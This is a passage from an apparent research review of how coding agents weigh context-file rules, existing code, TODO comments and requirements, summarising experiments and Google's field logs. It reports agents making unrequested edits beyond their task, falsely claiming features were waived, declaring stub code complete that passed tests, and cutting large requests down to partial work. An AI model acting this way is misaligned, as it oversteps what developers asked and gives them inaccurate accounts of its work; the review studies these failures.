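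However, a simpler explanation would lead to the same two predictions. Models may treat any explicit rule in prose as stronger than a pattern they have to infer from examples. An agent like that would also notice the conflict and follow the rule, and would change course when given another explicit rule that favored the code. Xu and Wu did not vary the channel, for example by moving the stale line into a file that the agent had to open, or by pasting the existing code into the prompt. Their experiment therefore shows that a statement of precedence controls the outcome, but not that the context file gets its weight from its message type.

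The trials by Mohammadi and colleagues come closer to varying the type of message that carries a rule, though not by design. The written standard, STYLE.md, was an ordinary file in the workspace, so the agent presumably read it with a tool, as it read the code. If only the type of message mattered, the standard and the code should have had equal authority, yet the agents always followed the standard. One possible reason is that the tasks directed them to it. The researchers had to rebuild the trials that had no standard because every task still told the agent to reread the missing file, which suggests that the other trials contained the same instruction. Under the *Model Spec*, such an instruction could delegate authority to STYLE.md. Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether the agents followed the standard because of its authority, because it was prose rather than code, or because of the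 order in which they read the two.

Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite combination by putting code in the user's message, where it had the full standing of an instruction. All six existing endpoints returned identifiers as numbers, but a code snippet in the task description returned one as a string. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still returned numbers in all 15 runs. When it was told in a sentence to return strings and to give that request priority over the existing code, it returned strings in all 15. GPT-6 Sol followed the snippet alone in 15 of 15 runs. For at least one model, then, putting the code in a user message was not enough, and the guidance had to be a stated rule. Because the rule and its claim to priority were tested together, the experiment does not show which of them made the difference.

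Xu and Wu also cite *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which placed contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's input. Over 916 runs with nine older models, rules in project files tied for the highest precedence with system prompts and user instructions, ahead of rules in the descriptions of tools and of skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. This confirms that agents rank project files high among instructions. But every conflict was between two rules, and a tool's description explains how to use the tool and is different from its output, so the result is only weak evidence of how agents weigh a rule against code.

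Authority and the form of the guidance probably both matter, in proportions that may differ between models. An experiment could separate their effects by presenting the same rule and the same code in each kind of message. It is already fairly clear that a team can't count on agents to correct the project's rules from the code they read unless someone has told them to.

### The code-first sentence

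In the other 160 runs of their experiment, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user-level context file, which belongs to the developer and applies to every project on their machine. They used it to instruct the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and existing code disagreed, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
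|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 81 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The increase of 87.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of 83.6 to 90.9, based on resampling the projects. Both harnesses put the user-level file before the project's own, so the increase is not due to the sentence coming last. Xu and Wu attribute it to the sentence directly addressing disagreements between text and code, which no line in the project file did. Most other instructions are unaffected. For example, "Run the tests before you commit" keeps its effect because no code contradicts it.

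This is a strong result for outdated text. The developer doesn't have to know which lines are wrong, and the list of conflicts shows the team what to correct. Telling agents to follow the code is also likely to work better than deleting the file. In the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents without a standard followed the code in only 33% of decisions, compared with 91.4% here. The experiments differ in many ways, but agents seem to need an instruction to copy the code even when nothing tells them to do otherwise.

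### The same sentence during a migration

Suppose the modules in one of those 40 projects all use `print`, and the team decided last week to move to logging. It added "Use logging for status messages" to the context file, wanting new code to comply at once and old modules to follow over the coming months. The agent would receive exactly the same text and code as in the experiment. With the code-first sentence, it would almost certainly write `print`, and the 91.4% counted as success would be the rate at which agents worked against the migration.

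In the TypeScript project that Ghimire and Damian examined, which was removing the MUI library, an agent that followed the code over the rule would find MUI throughout the interface and build the next screen with it, adding to the examples that the next agent found. Agents would keep following the old code until the team had removed most of the imports by other means, and by then the rule would hardly be needed.

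Nobody has run this test, and agents might not apply the sentence so literally. It refers to "documentation" and "conventions", and an agent could decide that "never import MUI" is neither. Xu and Wu's experiment covered 16 kinds of choice, but none was a ban on a library. Still, "follow the existing code" has no exception for migrations, and the agents in the experiment applied it consistently.

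As in the billing example, putting the code first works for a plan that the team hasn't begun, but it spreads the error when old code breaks a current rule by mistake. About one in six of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked were already broken when written. An agent told to put the code first would ignore all of them, whether the mismatch came from a migration, a mistake or a leftover.

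This matters more because a developer adds the sentence once, perhaps after a bad experience with one stale file, and it then applies in every project, including any in the middle of a migration. A colleague without the sentence will get the opposite code from the same repository. Xu and Wu also suggest that harness makers put the rule in their system prompts, which would extend it to projects whose developers have never heard of it.

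The half of the sentence that asks for a report has none of these problems. A list of conflicts is useful whether the text is a plan, a leftover or a sound rule that somebody broke, and it would at least show the team behind the logging migration that the agent had gone back to `print`. Xu and Wu tested the two halves only together, so their results don't show whether asking for a report is enough on its own to make Codex CLI mention conflicts and leave old code alone.

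### Rules that all the existing code breaks

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing a migration at its start. They wrote all six endpoints of their web API in one form and asked the agent to add a new endpoint in another, so the existing code had no examples of the target form. The written rule required the agent to return identifiers as strings "in the new endpoint" and gave this precedence over the existing handlers. They ran the same test on whether to wrap each response in an outer `data` field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol each had 15 runs on both choices, and a run counted as a success if it used the target form and passed the tests.

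| Guidance in the task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule with stated priority | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule worked equally well in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, succeeding in all 60 runs. The researchers then tested the second choice in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They first set the handlers nearest the new endpoint to the old form. Without a rule, none of the 120 runs used the outer field. With a rule in the context file, 117 of 120 runs used the outer field and passed the tests. Of the other three, two kept the old form and one used the new form but failed a test.

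So agents can continue a migration even when all the old code contradicts the new rule. But the wording of the rule in this experiment removed the hardest part of the decision, because it specified which code the rule covered and gave it priority over the rest. Real migration rules are rarely this explicit. The experiment is a good model of a rule that a team has already put into effect for new code, but it does not show what agents would do with only "we are moving to string identifiers".

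Earlier stages of the same study tested whether agents would learn a new form from code the team had already migrated, without a written rule. The agent had to add an endpoint for tasks, and the researchers varied how many of the three existing task endpoints used the new form. The agent adopted it in 21% of runs when one endpoint used it, 49% when two did and 96% when all three did. The three endpoints for projects, a different part of the same API, had almost no influence. When only those had changed, agents adopted the new form in 13 of 1,079 runs (1.2%).

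It also mattered which endpoints used the new style. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted a new naming style in 11 of 15 runs when only the endpoint that lists tasks used it, and in none when the other two task endpoints used it instead. A migration done one part at a time would therefore not spread by example, at least in this small API. Each part would stay in the old form until somebody changed it or wrote a rule.

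This also makes "follow the existing code" ambiguous in a half-migrated project, because the existing code follows two styles. These results suggest that an agent would copy whatever code was closest to the new function, so it would write old-style code in old areas and new-style code in migrated ones. Some teams would be content with that, but it would keep the migration from reaching any area where nobody had started it.

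### Which experiments resemble plans

None of these experiments gave the agent a rule that anyone had marked as a future goal. They can still be sorted by the real situation they most resemble:

| Experiment | Closest real situation | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues, standard better than the code | A planned improvement, or a current rule that the code breaks by mistake | Followed the standard in every trial |
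| Mohammadi and colleagues, standard worse than the code | An outdated rule | Followed the standard in every trial |
| Xu and Wu, no added sentence | An outdated rule | Followed the file in 90.1% of choices |
| Xu and Wu, code-first sentence | An outdated rule, with advice that suits it | Followed the code in 91.4% of choices |
| Zhu and colleagues, written rule in the task | A migration that already binds new code | Succeeded in 59 of 60 runs |

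The labels depend partly on plausibility. Teams seldom plan to make their code worse, so a standard that prescribes bad practice looks outdated, while one that prescribes good practice could be a plan. Many of Xu and Wu's files could also pass for plans, since each convention appeared in both directions. The agents behaved much the same throughout and seem to follow the written rule by default, whatever its history. This happens to suit a migration that covers new code, but it is wrong for an outdated rule, a template line or a plan that nobody has begun.

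Ghimire and Damian propose, as future work, a controlled experiment on whether an agent follows the text, the code or neither when the code already breaks a written rule. Xu and Wu, and Zhu and colleagues, have partly answered this for conventions such as logging and identifier formats. The import rules that Ghimire and Damian studied are still untested, and so is the effect of telling the agent why the rule and the code disagree. A suitable experiment would keep the repository and the rule fixed and vary only a short note describing the rule as a goal, a leftover or a requirement that the old code violates. Another untested case is a project rule written to override existing code, read by an agent whose user-level file gives priority to the code. Both instructions would reach the model in the same message, so the *Model Spec*'s preference for the later message would not settle which one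 to follow.

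## What do agents do when they come across a TODO comment?

They usually ignore it. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) reports that coding agents at Google took no action in 94% of their encounters with TODO comments that cite a ticket. When an agent did follow up the ticket, the developer usually hadn't asked it to, and sometimes the agent changed code as a result. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on what the comment was for.

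### What a TODO comment can be

Programmers use TODO comments for more than unfinished tasks. In *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,863 TODO comments from 53 popular Java projects. About 60% described a task, such as adding a feature or removing a workaround. The other 40% pointed out a problem, made a suggestion or raised a question without naming a task. In Mockito, a testing library, one programmer used a TODO comment only to ask whether the code could avoid a certain error and whether the error message could be better. The programmer was not sure that either was feasible, so an agent that made either change would be deciding something the programmer had left open.

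Some TODO comments are placeholders that development tools insert automatically, such as "TODO Auto-generated method stub" in a new empty function. Wang and colleagues found about 13 of these in a sample of 150 unclear comments that described no task.

In many other TODO comments, programmers admit to taking a shortcut. Shortcuts that save time now but create more work later are called technical debt, and researchers call it self-admitted technical debt when the programmer acknowledges it in a comment. Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *Wait For It*, read 286 such admissions that developers had since removed from five open-source projects. In 44% of them the code lacked some function, and in 17% it needed restructuring. Another 15% were requests for clarification, such as "TODO why zero?".

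Developers now write these admissions about AI-generated code too. *"TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created"* (2026) examined 81 comments that mention generative AI and admit to technical debt. In 17 of them, the developer had put off testing, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". If an agent wrote a test, saw it pass and deleted that comment, it might remove the only sign that no person had checked the code.

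Maipradit and colleagues also identified admissions they call "on-hold", in which the developer is waiting for an event, or for a change to other software, before doing the work. One of their examples is a comment from Gerrit, a code review tool: "TODO: remove this code when Guice fixes its issue 745". Guice is a separate library, and Gerrit presumably needs the code until Guice's maintainers fix the bug. An agent that removed the code early could bring back the problem it works around. On-hold comments are uncommon, making up 27 of the 286 admissions and 293 of about 5,500 in a larger collection from 15 projects.

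The terms used for rules also apply to comments that begin with "TODO". A task comment is usually a plan, an on-hold comment is a plan with a start condition, and a comment about finished work is outdated.

### How long TODO comments last

Developers left TODO comments in place for months or years before coding agents existed. By the end of 2022, developers had resolved only 14.5% of the comments that Wang and colleagues tracked, taking an average of 166 days. Most of the rest were apparently still in the code, although the researchers lost track of a comment when its file was renamed.

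Clear TODO comments were resolved only slightly more often than vague ones (15.7% versus 13.2%), but much sooner (after an average of 99 days versus 235). Wang and colleagues rated 47% of the comments as low quality, including any that consisted only of a link to a ticket. They argue that a reader should be able to understand the task from the comment itself, since a project may later move, merge or delete the ticket.

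An agent that finds a deleted TODO comment in a project's history can't assume that the team finished the task. In 58% of the removals that Maipradit and colleagues studied, the change did not fix the problem, and developers had often deleted the comment together with the code around it. Wang and colleagues found a much lower figure, 17.5%. The studies covered different projects, and Maipradit and colleagues included admissions that weren't TODO comments, so the rate probably varies a lot.

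On-hold comments tend to disappear sooner. In a second study, *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020) collected 1,530 ticket-citing code comments from ten Java projects. Only 133, or 8.7%, were on hold. The others mostly cited a ticket to explain the code. Developers had removed 93 of the on-hold comments, after a median of 42 days. The other 40 were still there, so the typical on-hold comment lasts longer than 42 days.

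After the ticket closed, developers removed about half of the on-hold comments within a day, but took more than a year to remove 13% of them. These percentages are probably based on only 30 comments, because developers had removed most of the others before the ticket closed. They may have done so because they close the ticket only after merging the fix.

Researchers built tools to find comments that are no longer needed. The 2020 study trained a classifier to recognize on-hold wording, such as "remove after" followed by a ticket number. In tests, 79% of the comments it flagged were on hold, and it found 70% of all on-hold comments. A program then checked whether each comment's ticket had closed as fixed. This was true for 10 of the 40 on-hold comments still in the code.

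Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, used code history to find TODO comments whose tasks were already done. They trained a model called TDCleaner on commits from popular Python and Java projects. It compares a TODO comment with a nearby code change and the developer's description of that change, then estimates whether the change completed the task. In clusterfuzz, a Google testing tool, a TODO comment to remove `include_strategies` after a refactor stayed in the code for over a year after someone had removed `include_strategies`. The researchers reported 18 suspected obsolete comments to various projects, whose developers had confirmed and removed nine by the time of publication.

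### Google's field study

Saccone and Garikapati studied what agents do with TODO comments in ordinary work, using Google's logs of agent sessions, which cover thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of steps. Nobody could read that many sessions, so they limited the study to comments that begin with TODO or FIXME and cite a bug ticket. A program could then check whether the agent had acted on the ticket, whether the developer's prompt had asked for it, and whether the ticket was still open.

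Of the sessions in which an agent read files, 13% included at least one such comment. The published percentages give these approximate counts:

| | Published share | Per 10,000 file-reading sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent came across a ticket-linked TODO comment | 13% of sessions | 1,300 |
| It acted on the ticket | 6% of encounters | 78 |
| The developer had not asked for this | 83% of sessions with action | 65 |
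| Unprompted, and the ticket was closed | 41% of unprompted detours | 27 |
| Unprompted, and the ticket was open | 57% of unprompted detours | 37 |
| Unprompted, open, and the agent edited code | 39% of the row above | 14 |

The remaining 2% of unprompted detours led to tickets that were duplicates or that the agent had no permission to read. Most of the closed tickets were for bugs that someone had fixed, and the rest were obsolete or for bugs the team had decided not to fix.

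These counts may be too low because they apply the 6%, which is a share of encounters, to whole sessions. An agent can come across several TODO comments in one session. If the average exposed session contained three, and the agent decided about each one independently, it would act on at least one in about 17% of exposed sessions. The counts from the second row down would then be nearly three times as high.

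Even so, in about 14 of every 10,000 sessions, an agent edited code for an open ticket that nobody had mentioned. Google's agents run millions of sessions a month, and at that rate they would make about 1,400 unrequested edits per million sessions. The true total is higher, because this count leaves out edits for closed tickets, which Saccone and Garikapati don't report. Those edits would be the worst, because the agent would be changing code for a problem that the team had already fixed or decided not to fix.

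### Do agents treat TODO comments as calls to action?

In Saccone and Garikapati's study, agents skimmed past the TODO comment 94% of the time and took unprompted action in only about 5% of encounters. The paper's opening claim that agents see "a call to action" in what people easily skim past is therefore not supported as a description of typical behavior. The study also has no figures for people, who may well follow up a TODO comment now and then when they read unfamiliar code. Acting on an old TODO comment already seemed a risk in 2021, before agents were doing it, when Gao and colleagues justified their tool with an imagined programmer who tries to carry out a task that someone has already finished.

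Some of the 6% was probably good practice. An agent about to change an unfamiliar function has reason to read a ticket mentioned beside it, as a careful programmer would. In 61% of the unprompted detours to open tickets, the agent only looked things up. An agent usually has to open a ticket to learn that it is closed, so a lookup that ends there takes some time but prevents a worse mistake. Saccone and Garikapati describe one agent that was investigating an unrelated bug when it found a TODO comment in `SurfaceControlTest.java`. The agent spent several steps reading about the ticket mentioned in the comment, which Google's engineers had fixed in 2023. Saccone and Garikapati class their examples as trivial to minor detours.

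On the other hand, the study could have missed some of the influence of TODO comments, because it counted only actions that targeted the ticket. Suppose an agent is adding refunds to the billing project and reads `# TODO(bug/123): switch to integer cents` above the existing functions. It might write the refund in cents without opening the ticket. That is over-enforcement, but the study would probably have counted the comment as ignored.

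We also can't infer much from the 94% figure about TODO comments without a ticket, which give the agent nothing to look up. An agent might be less likely to act on them for that reason, or more likely because nothing would show that the work was finished or on hold. The figure also comes from one company, whose agents could search its tickets and internal documents. An agent without those tools could not make the same detours.

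The 94% is compatible with the experiments on written rules, where agents followed the text about nine times in ten, because those rules applied to code that the agent had to write anyway, so it had to choose one form or the other. Most TODO comments concern something outside the task, and the agent can leave them alone without deciding anything. Agents may be much more likely to comply when a TODO comment bears directly on the new code, as in the refund example, but nobody seems to have measured this.

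### What a detour costs

In sessions with an unprompted detour, agents took 70% more steps and used 77% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and developers waited 105% longer, or just over twice as long.

Saccone and Garikapati calculated these figures with a regression, which let them compare sessions while adjusting for the developer, code complexity, task type, model class, number of files read, length of the first prompt and the step at which the comment appeared. They also accounted for the similarity between sessions by the same developer, which would otherwise make the results look more certain than they are. Chance alone would very rarely produce differences as large as these three (p < 0.0001 for each).

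However, the detours were not randomly assigned. A puzzling bug makes a session longer and also gives the agent a reason to look up every ticket it finds. Adjusting for task type would not remove this bias, because two bug fixes can differ greatly in difficulty. Long sessions also offer more opportunities for a detour, so some of the extra length may cause the detours rather than result from them. With so many sessions, such a bias would produce a tiny p-value as easily as a real effect.

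Adjusting for the number of files read could bias the result the other way, because a detour makes an agent read more files, and comparing only sessions with similar numbers of files hides part of the detour's effect. Google's logs record every step, so counting the steps spent on the unrequested ticket would avoid most of these problems.

An experiment could settle the question better by giving agents two copies of a repository that differ only in whether the obsolete TODO comments are there. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) used a similar design in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They made six pairs of repositories that behave the same way but differ in how clean the code is, and ran Claude Code on 33 tasks for a total of 660 trials. Claude Code passed the hidden tests equally often in both versions, but in the cleaner one it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had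 already read 34% less often.

Even if detours caused all of the extra token use, about 65 in 10,000 sessions would use 77% more tokens, which adds roughly 0.5% to the total if those sessions are otherwise typical. That could easily justify a cleanup at a company of Google's size, but it's a smaller inefficiency than the headline percentages suggest. The unrequested edits matter more, because a person has to notice them.

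### Why an open ticket does not authorize the work

More than half of the agents' unprompted detours from their tasks led to open tickets, so the work was often real and unfinished. In one case, an agent investigating a bug found a TODO comment, searched Google's code and internal documents several times, and then changed a component called `ModelDownloaderV1`. When the developer objected, the agent admitted it had wrongly widened the task.

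An open ticket doesn't mean the team has decided to do the work now. Saccone and Garikapati counted tickets marked new, assigned or accepted as open. A new ticket may be a report that the team hasn't looked at yet. An assigned ticket normally has an owner, who may be halfway through a different fix. The team may also have postponed the work on purpose, and a developer's request for something else doesn't reverse that decision.

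For an on-hold comment, an open ticket is a reason to leave the code alone. Gerrit's workaround should stay while Guice's issue 745 is open, and can probably be removed once Guice's maintainers fix the issue. For an ordinary TODO comment, by contrast, a closed ticket suggests that the work is finished. Saccone and Garikapati describe the closed tickets in their data as dead ends, but some may have belonged to on-hold comments whose work could now begin. There were probably few of these if Google's code resembles the Java projects in the 2020 study, where 8.7% of comments that cite a ticket were on hold. The share among TODO comments is presumably higher.

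Two comments in Apache Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, show that a closed ticket can call for different responses. Maipradit and colleagues reported both comments to the developers because the tickets named in them had closed. The first comment said that a function's return type would change once HADOOP-6223 was complete. The type had already changed, so the developers accepted a patch to remove the comment. The second said to mark a method as deprecated along with the work in HADOOP-1230. That ticket had closed long before, but nobody had marked the method. An agent that assumed the work was done because the ticket was closed would have deleted the only reminder of it. The developers agreed that the work was still needed, but found it complicated enough to discuss separately.

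### Google's TODO cleaner

Google responded by having other agents remove the obsolete comments. These agents searched all of the company's code for TODO comments whose tickets were fixed or obsolete. Saccone and Garikapati found that a ticket's status was not enough to tell whether the comment still mattered, which fits the Hadoop cases. The agents also examined the history of the ticket, the file and the related code, sometimes back several years. An agent proposed a deletion only if it could confirm that both the comment and the intention behind it were obsolete, and a person then reviewed the proposal.

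Over six months, the cleaner removed thousands of comments. Reviewers accepted more than 95% of its proposals, a good result for a job that requires judgment about old decisions. That rate is much higher than TDCleaner's nine confirmations out of 18, although some developers in that study may not have replied.

Still, an acceptance rate depends on how carefully the reviewers checked. Deleting a comment can't break a program, and a reviewer who doesn't remember a ticket from years ago has little reason to reject the deletion. The rate also doesn't show how many obsolete comments the cleaner left behind. Saccone and Garikapati don't report whether agents made fewer detours afterward, which was the purpose of the cleanup.

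The cleaner could not have prevented most of the detours. It deletes a comment only after its ticket has closed, and 57% of the unprompted detours involved comments whose tickets were still open. The team has good reason to keep those comments, since somebody may still want the work they describe. For these comments, the agent's response has to change. For example, it could mention the TODO comment to the developer and carry on with its task.

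### Products that turn TODO comments into tasks

Several products deliberately use TODO comments as a source of work, and they differ in when a person has to approve it. Google's coding agent, Jules, has the most cautious version. It scans a repository for TODO comments and drafts a plan for each one it judges it can resolve (Google, *Enable suggested tasks to let Jules find issues proactively*, 2025). A developer has to turn on the scan for each repository, and can then read the reasoning behind a suggestion and either click Start or dismiss it (Google, *Suggested Tasks*). Each suggestion also comes with a confidence score (Google, *Continuous AI Overview*).

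Jules can no longer be used for new work. Google is merging it into its Antigravity platform (Europa Press, *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules*, 2026). Users had until November 11, 2026 to finish their sessions, and the service is now read-only until it closes on December 31 (ryanvale, *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手*, 2026).

In both Visual Studio Code and OpenHands, agents work on TODO comments that somebody has singled out for them. Visual Studio Code is a widely used code editor, and its *Explore Agentic Development* describes a menu on each TODO comment with the option "Delegate to coding agent". When a developer chooses it, GitHub's Copilot agent does the work in a new pull request. OpenHands, an open-source agent, offers a workflow that scans the whole repository but acts only on comments marked `TODO(openhands)`. It opens a separate pull request for each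 one and chooses reviewers who know the code.

Tembo, another coding service, turns any line containing "TODO" into a task without requiring such a choice or any configuration. It waits for approval only before merging the result. This approval step protects the main code but leaves the reviewer to work out whether the task made sense. A pull request that removed Gerrit's workaround would look like a cleanup, and the reviewer would have to know, or look up, whether Guice had fixed its bug. If it hadn't, and the project's tests didn't cover the workaround, nothing else would reveal the mistake.

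Since August 2025, GitHub Copilot has acted on a pull request comment only if the comment mentions @copilot and its author has permission to change the repository. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that people can therefore leave notes and thoughts without Copilot "interpreting them as commands". The marker in `TODO(openhands)` similarly shows that a comment in code is addressed to an agent, while an ordinary TODO comment doesn't show whether its author was addressing an agent, a colleague or nobody in particular.

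An agent that looks for work on its own also needs to judge which comments are worth raising. Google's *Measuring What Matters with Jules* argues that developers should test whether such agents can tell when to interrupt a person and when to stay silent, and notes that existing benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can complete an assigned task. An agent could score perfectly on those benchmarks and still start the migration to integer cents when asked to fix a typo.

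## When do agents treat current requirements as optional?

On large tasks, coding agents sometimes drop part of the work, and some have falsely claimed that requirements were waived. In ordinary commits, agents appear never to follow more than a third of the context-file instructions that researchers could check, although faulty measurement probably explains part of this. Telling agents to ignore doubtful text could therefore give them another reason to skip requirements that still apply.

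### Waivers that nobody gave

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The programs ranged from `cat`, which prints files, to `make`, which builds software from source code. The agents could not read the original code or run the original programs.

The work had five stages. Agents first turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests. They then designed the program and listed the manual's gaps and ambiguities, which a person settled. Next, they wrote the code one checklist item at a time. Fresh agents then compared the program with the manual, and others looked for security flaws. Both groups sent any faults back for repair.

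Agents were allowed to defer an item only if it did not apply to the target system, such as a feature documented for another platform. Yet they "would often claim that a feature had been waived" and leave it out, although the plan contained no waiver and the person in charge had approved none. Shafique and colleagues do not count these cases in their account of the coding stage, so the rate is unknown.

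They don't explain where the claims came from either, so the two explanations here are guesses. The workflow had a legitimate category of deferred items, and agents may have stretched it to cover features they had not built. The larger programs also took hundreds of commits, so an agent could have mistaken an earlier agent's remark about postponing something for a decision to postpone it.

A general instruction to ignore doubtful requirements would have been harmful in this project. Some manuals contradicted themselves, some tests required behavior that no manual mentioned, and some original programs did not behave as documented. Agents could have used any of these conflicts to justify leaving out a feature. The workflow instead sent such questions to a person, who could run the original program and see what it did.

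### Stubs that pass the tests

Agents also declared features complete when they had written only part of them. In `less`, which displays long files one screen at a time, they wrote code that accepted eleven command-line options but never used them. A user who typed one of these options would see no error message and no effect.

The eleven options survived four rounds of auditing and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, so a stub could pass them. The agents' version of `make` passed all the tests they had written and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Completing those features took about another week.

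Auditing agents could also invent requirements. The text-search program `grep` has an option that limits the number of matching lines, and its manual defines a negative limit as unlimited. An auditing agent decided that the program should reject negative numbers, and another agent changed the code accordingly. In the next audit, agents reread the manual and reversed the change.

When the researchers fed the programs random input, the rebuilt versions were typically as reliable as the originals, and often more so. But this test detects crashes and endless loops, so it would miss an option that does nothing.

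Stubs like these are a problem for the code-first sentence that Xu and Wu tested. The manual for `less` describes what each option does, but the rebuilt code accepts the option and ignores it. An agent that always trusted the code would treat the missing feature as intended, and might even change the manual to match. No experiment has tested this, and an agent might not apply the code-first sentence to a missing feature.

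### Instructions that agents seem never to follow

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked for under-enforcement in ordinary projects. They matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 repositories. A language model extracted the instructions from each context file and kept those that were explicit, called for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the project's files if followed. "Run the linter", for example, fails the last condition because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Another model then wrote a short script to check each remaining instruction.

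| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates found in context files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and checkable from files | 6,552 |
| Covered by an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Relevant to at least one commit | 2,053 |

According to the scripts, agents followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions (54.4%) in every relevant commit and 766 (37.3%) in none. They followed the other 171 (8.3%) in some relevant commits but not all.

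Small samples explain only part of this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 had just one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

The scripts are a bigger concern, because only 67 of the 94 (71.3%) that one of the researchers reviewed by hand checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as the requirement. If the instruction in a context file was to name test files after the module, "such as `test_parser.py`", a faulty script might check for a file with exactly that name, and nearly every commit would fail.

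If 29% of the scripts behind the 2,053 results were also wrong, about 590 instructions would be misjudged. In the worst case, all of them would be in the never-followed group and make up about three-quarters of it. The true share is probably much lower, because many scripts had the opposite fault. When given a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance. The researchers excluded such commits by file type, which would not catch every irrelevant one.

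The 37.3% is therefore only a rough estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which agents nearly always followed the written rule. One reason may be that the experiments tested only rules directly relevant to the task. The context files also came from a dataset that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues published in 2025, so the agents were probably older than those in the experiments.

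Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% versus 49.2% on average). Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, but the instructions in projects that used Copilot may have been easier to follow.

### Could the ignored rules have been plans?

Some of the instructions were probably plans, but the data can't show how many because Voria and colleagues did not record whether each one described current practice, a goal or something the project had abandoned. An instruction like "never import MUI" is explicit, concrete and checkable whether or not the team has finished removing the library.

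The method also overcounts violations of planned rules. The scripts checked all of each changed file after the commit, not just the lines the agent had changed. Suppose a team is removing MUI, and an agent fixes a typo in an old screen that still imports it. The script finds the import and reports a violation, although the agent did not add it. If agents worked mostly on old screens, the rule would fall into the never-followed group even if they never added an MUI import.

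The result would be the same for a current rule that old code breaks by mistake. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that existing violations could count against the agent but don't estimate how many did.

The figures for architecture instructions are consistent with some of the rules being plans. This category would include most import rules, and Ghimire and Damian's study found that existing code sometimes broke import rules from the start. Agents followed the median architecture instruction in none of its relevant commits, and average compliance was 38.2%. These figures are weak evidence because there were only 40 architecture instructions and the difference from other categories was not statistically reliable.

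The researchers could run the same scripts on the earlier versions of the changed files, since they saved each file as it was before and after each commit. If a file broke the rule in both versions, the agent may only have inherited the violation, but if only the later version broke it, the agent introduced the violation. This comparison wouldn't separate plans from old mistakes, but it would show how much of the 37.3% the agents introduced themselves.

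### Cutting down the request

A plan can become a current requirement when somebody asks an agent to carry it out. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 enhancement proposals, documents in which open-source projects describe a major change before building it. One proposed replacing Python's parser, which works out the structure of a program. The average proposal had about 5,000 words, and the developers who originally carried it out changed about 5,500 lines.

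The researchers tested 28 combinations of a model and a harness, and the best completed only 14 of the 100 tasks. To find out why, they had a language model read the record of each failed attempt without telling it the outcome. If an agent had called the work too large and submitted "only a subset, stubs, documentation, or a 'minimal' approximation", the reviewing model had to mark the scope as misjudged and usually the plan as flawed too. An agent that said it would "start with" one part and then went on to the rest did not count as cutting the scope.

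The researchers assigned one unit of blame to each failed task and divided it among all the errors they found in that task. The last row is the sum of their figures for all 28 combinations.

| Model and harness | Failed attempts analyzed | Blame on misjudged scope | Blame on a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code | 100 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 80 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
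| Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent | 74 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI | 96 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| All 28 combinations | 2,598 | 108.0 (4.2%) | 145.2 (5.6%) |

The benchmark doesn't show how often agents cut a request down. Its scores divide each attempt among the errors the agent made, and an agent that cut the scope usually made other errors too. A score of 8.9 therefore means that the problem occurred in at least nine attempts, and probably in two or three times as many. The label also covers agents that did more than the proposal asked, and the benchmark doesn't count stubs separately.

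The scores might also depend on how much an agent writes about its plans. Opus 5 completed 14 tasks in both harnesses in the table, but was blamed far more for misjudging scope in Claude Code. The harness may really affect how Opus 5 judges scope, or Opus 5 may have written less in mini-SWE-agent for the judging model to read.

The time limit doesn't explain most of the cuts. Agents had six hours for each task, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code, which had the highest score for misjudged scope, used 64 minutes on average.

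Most of the unfinished work came instead from agents that changed some of the necessary files and missed others. They received about 30 units of blame per combination on average. These agents may have meant to carry out the whole proposal. Telling them that every requirement is binding would not help them find the files they missed, though it might help an agent that had decided to submit only part of the proposal.

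### Reports that claim too much

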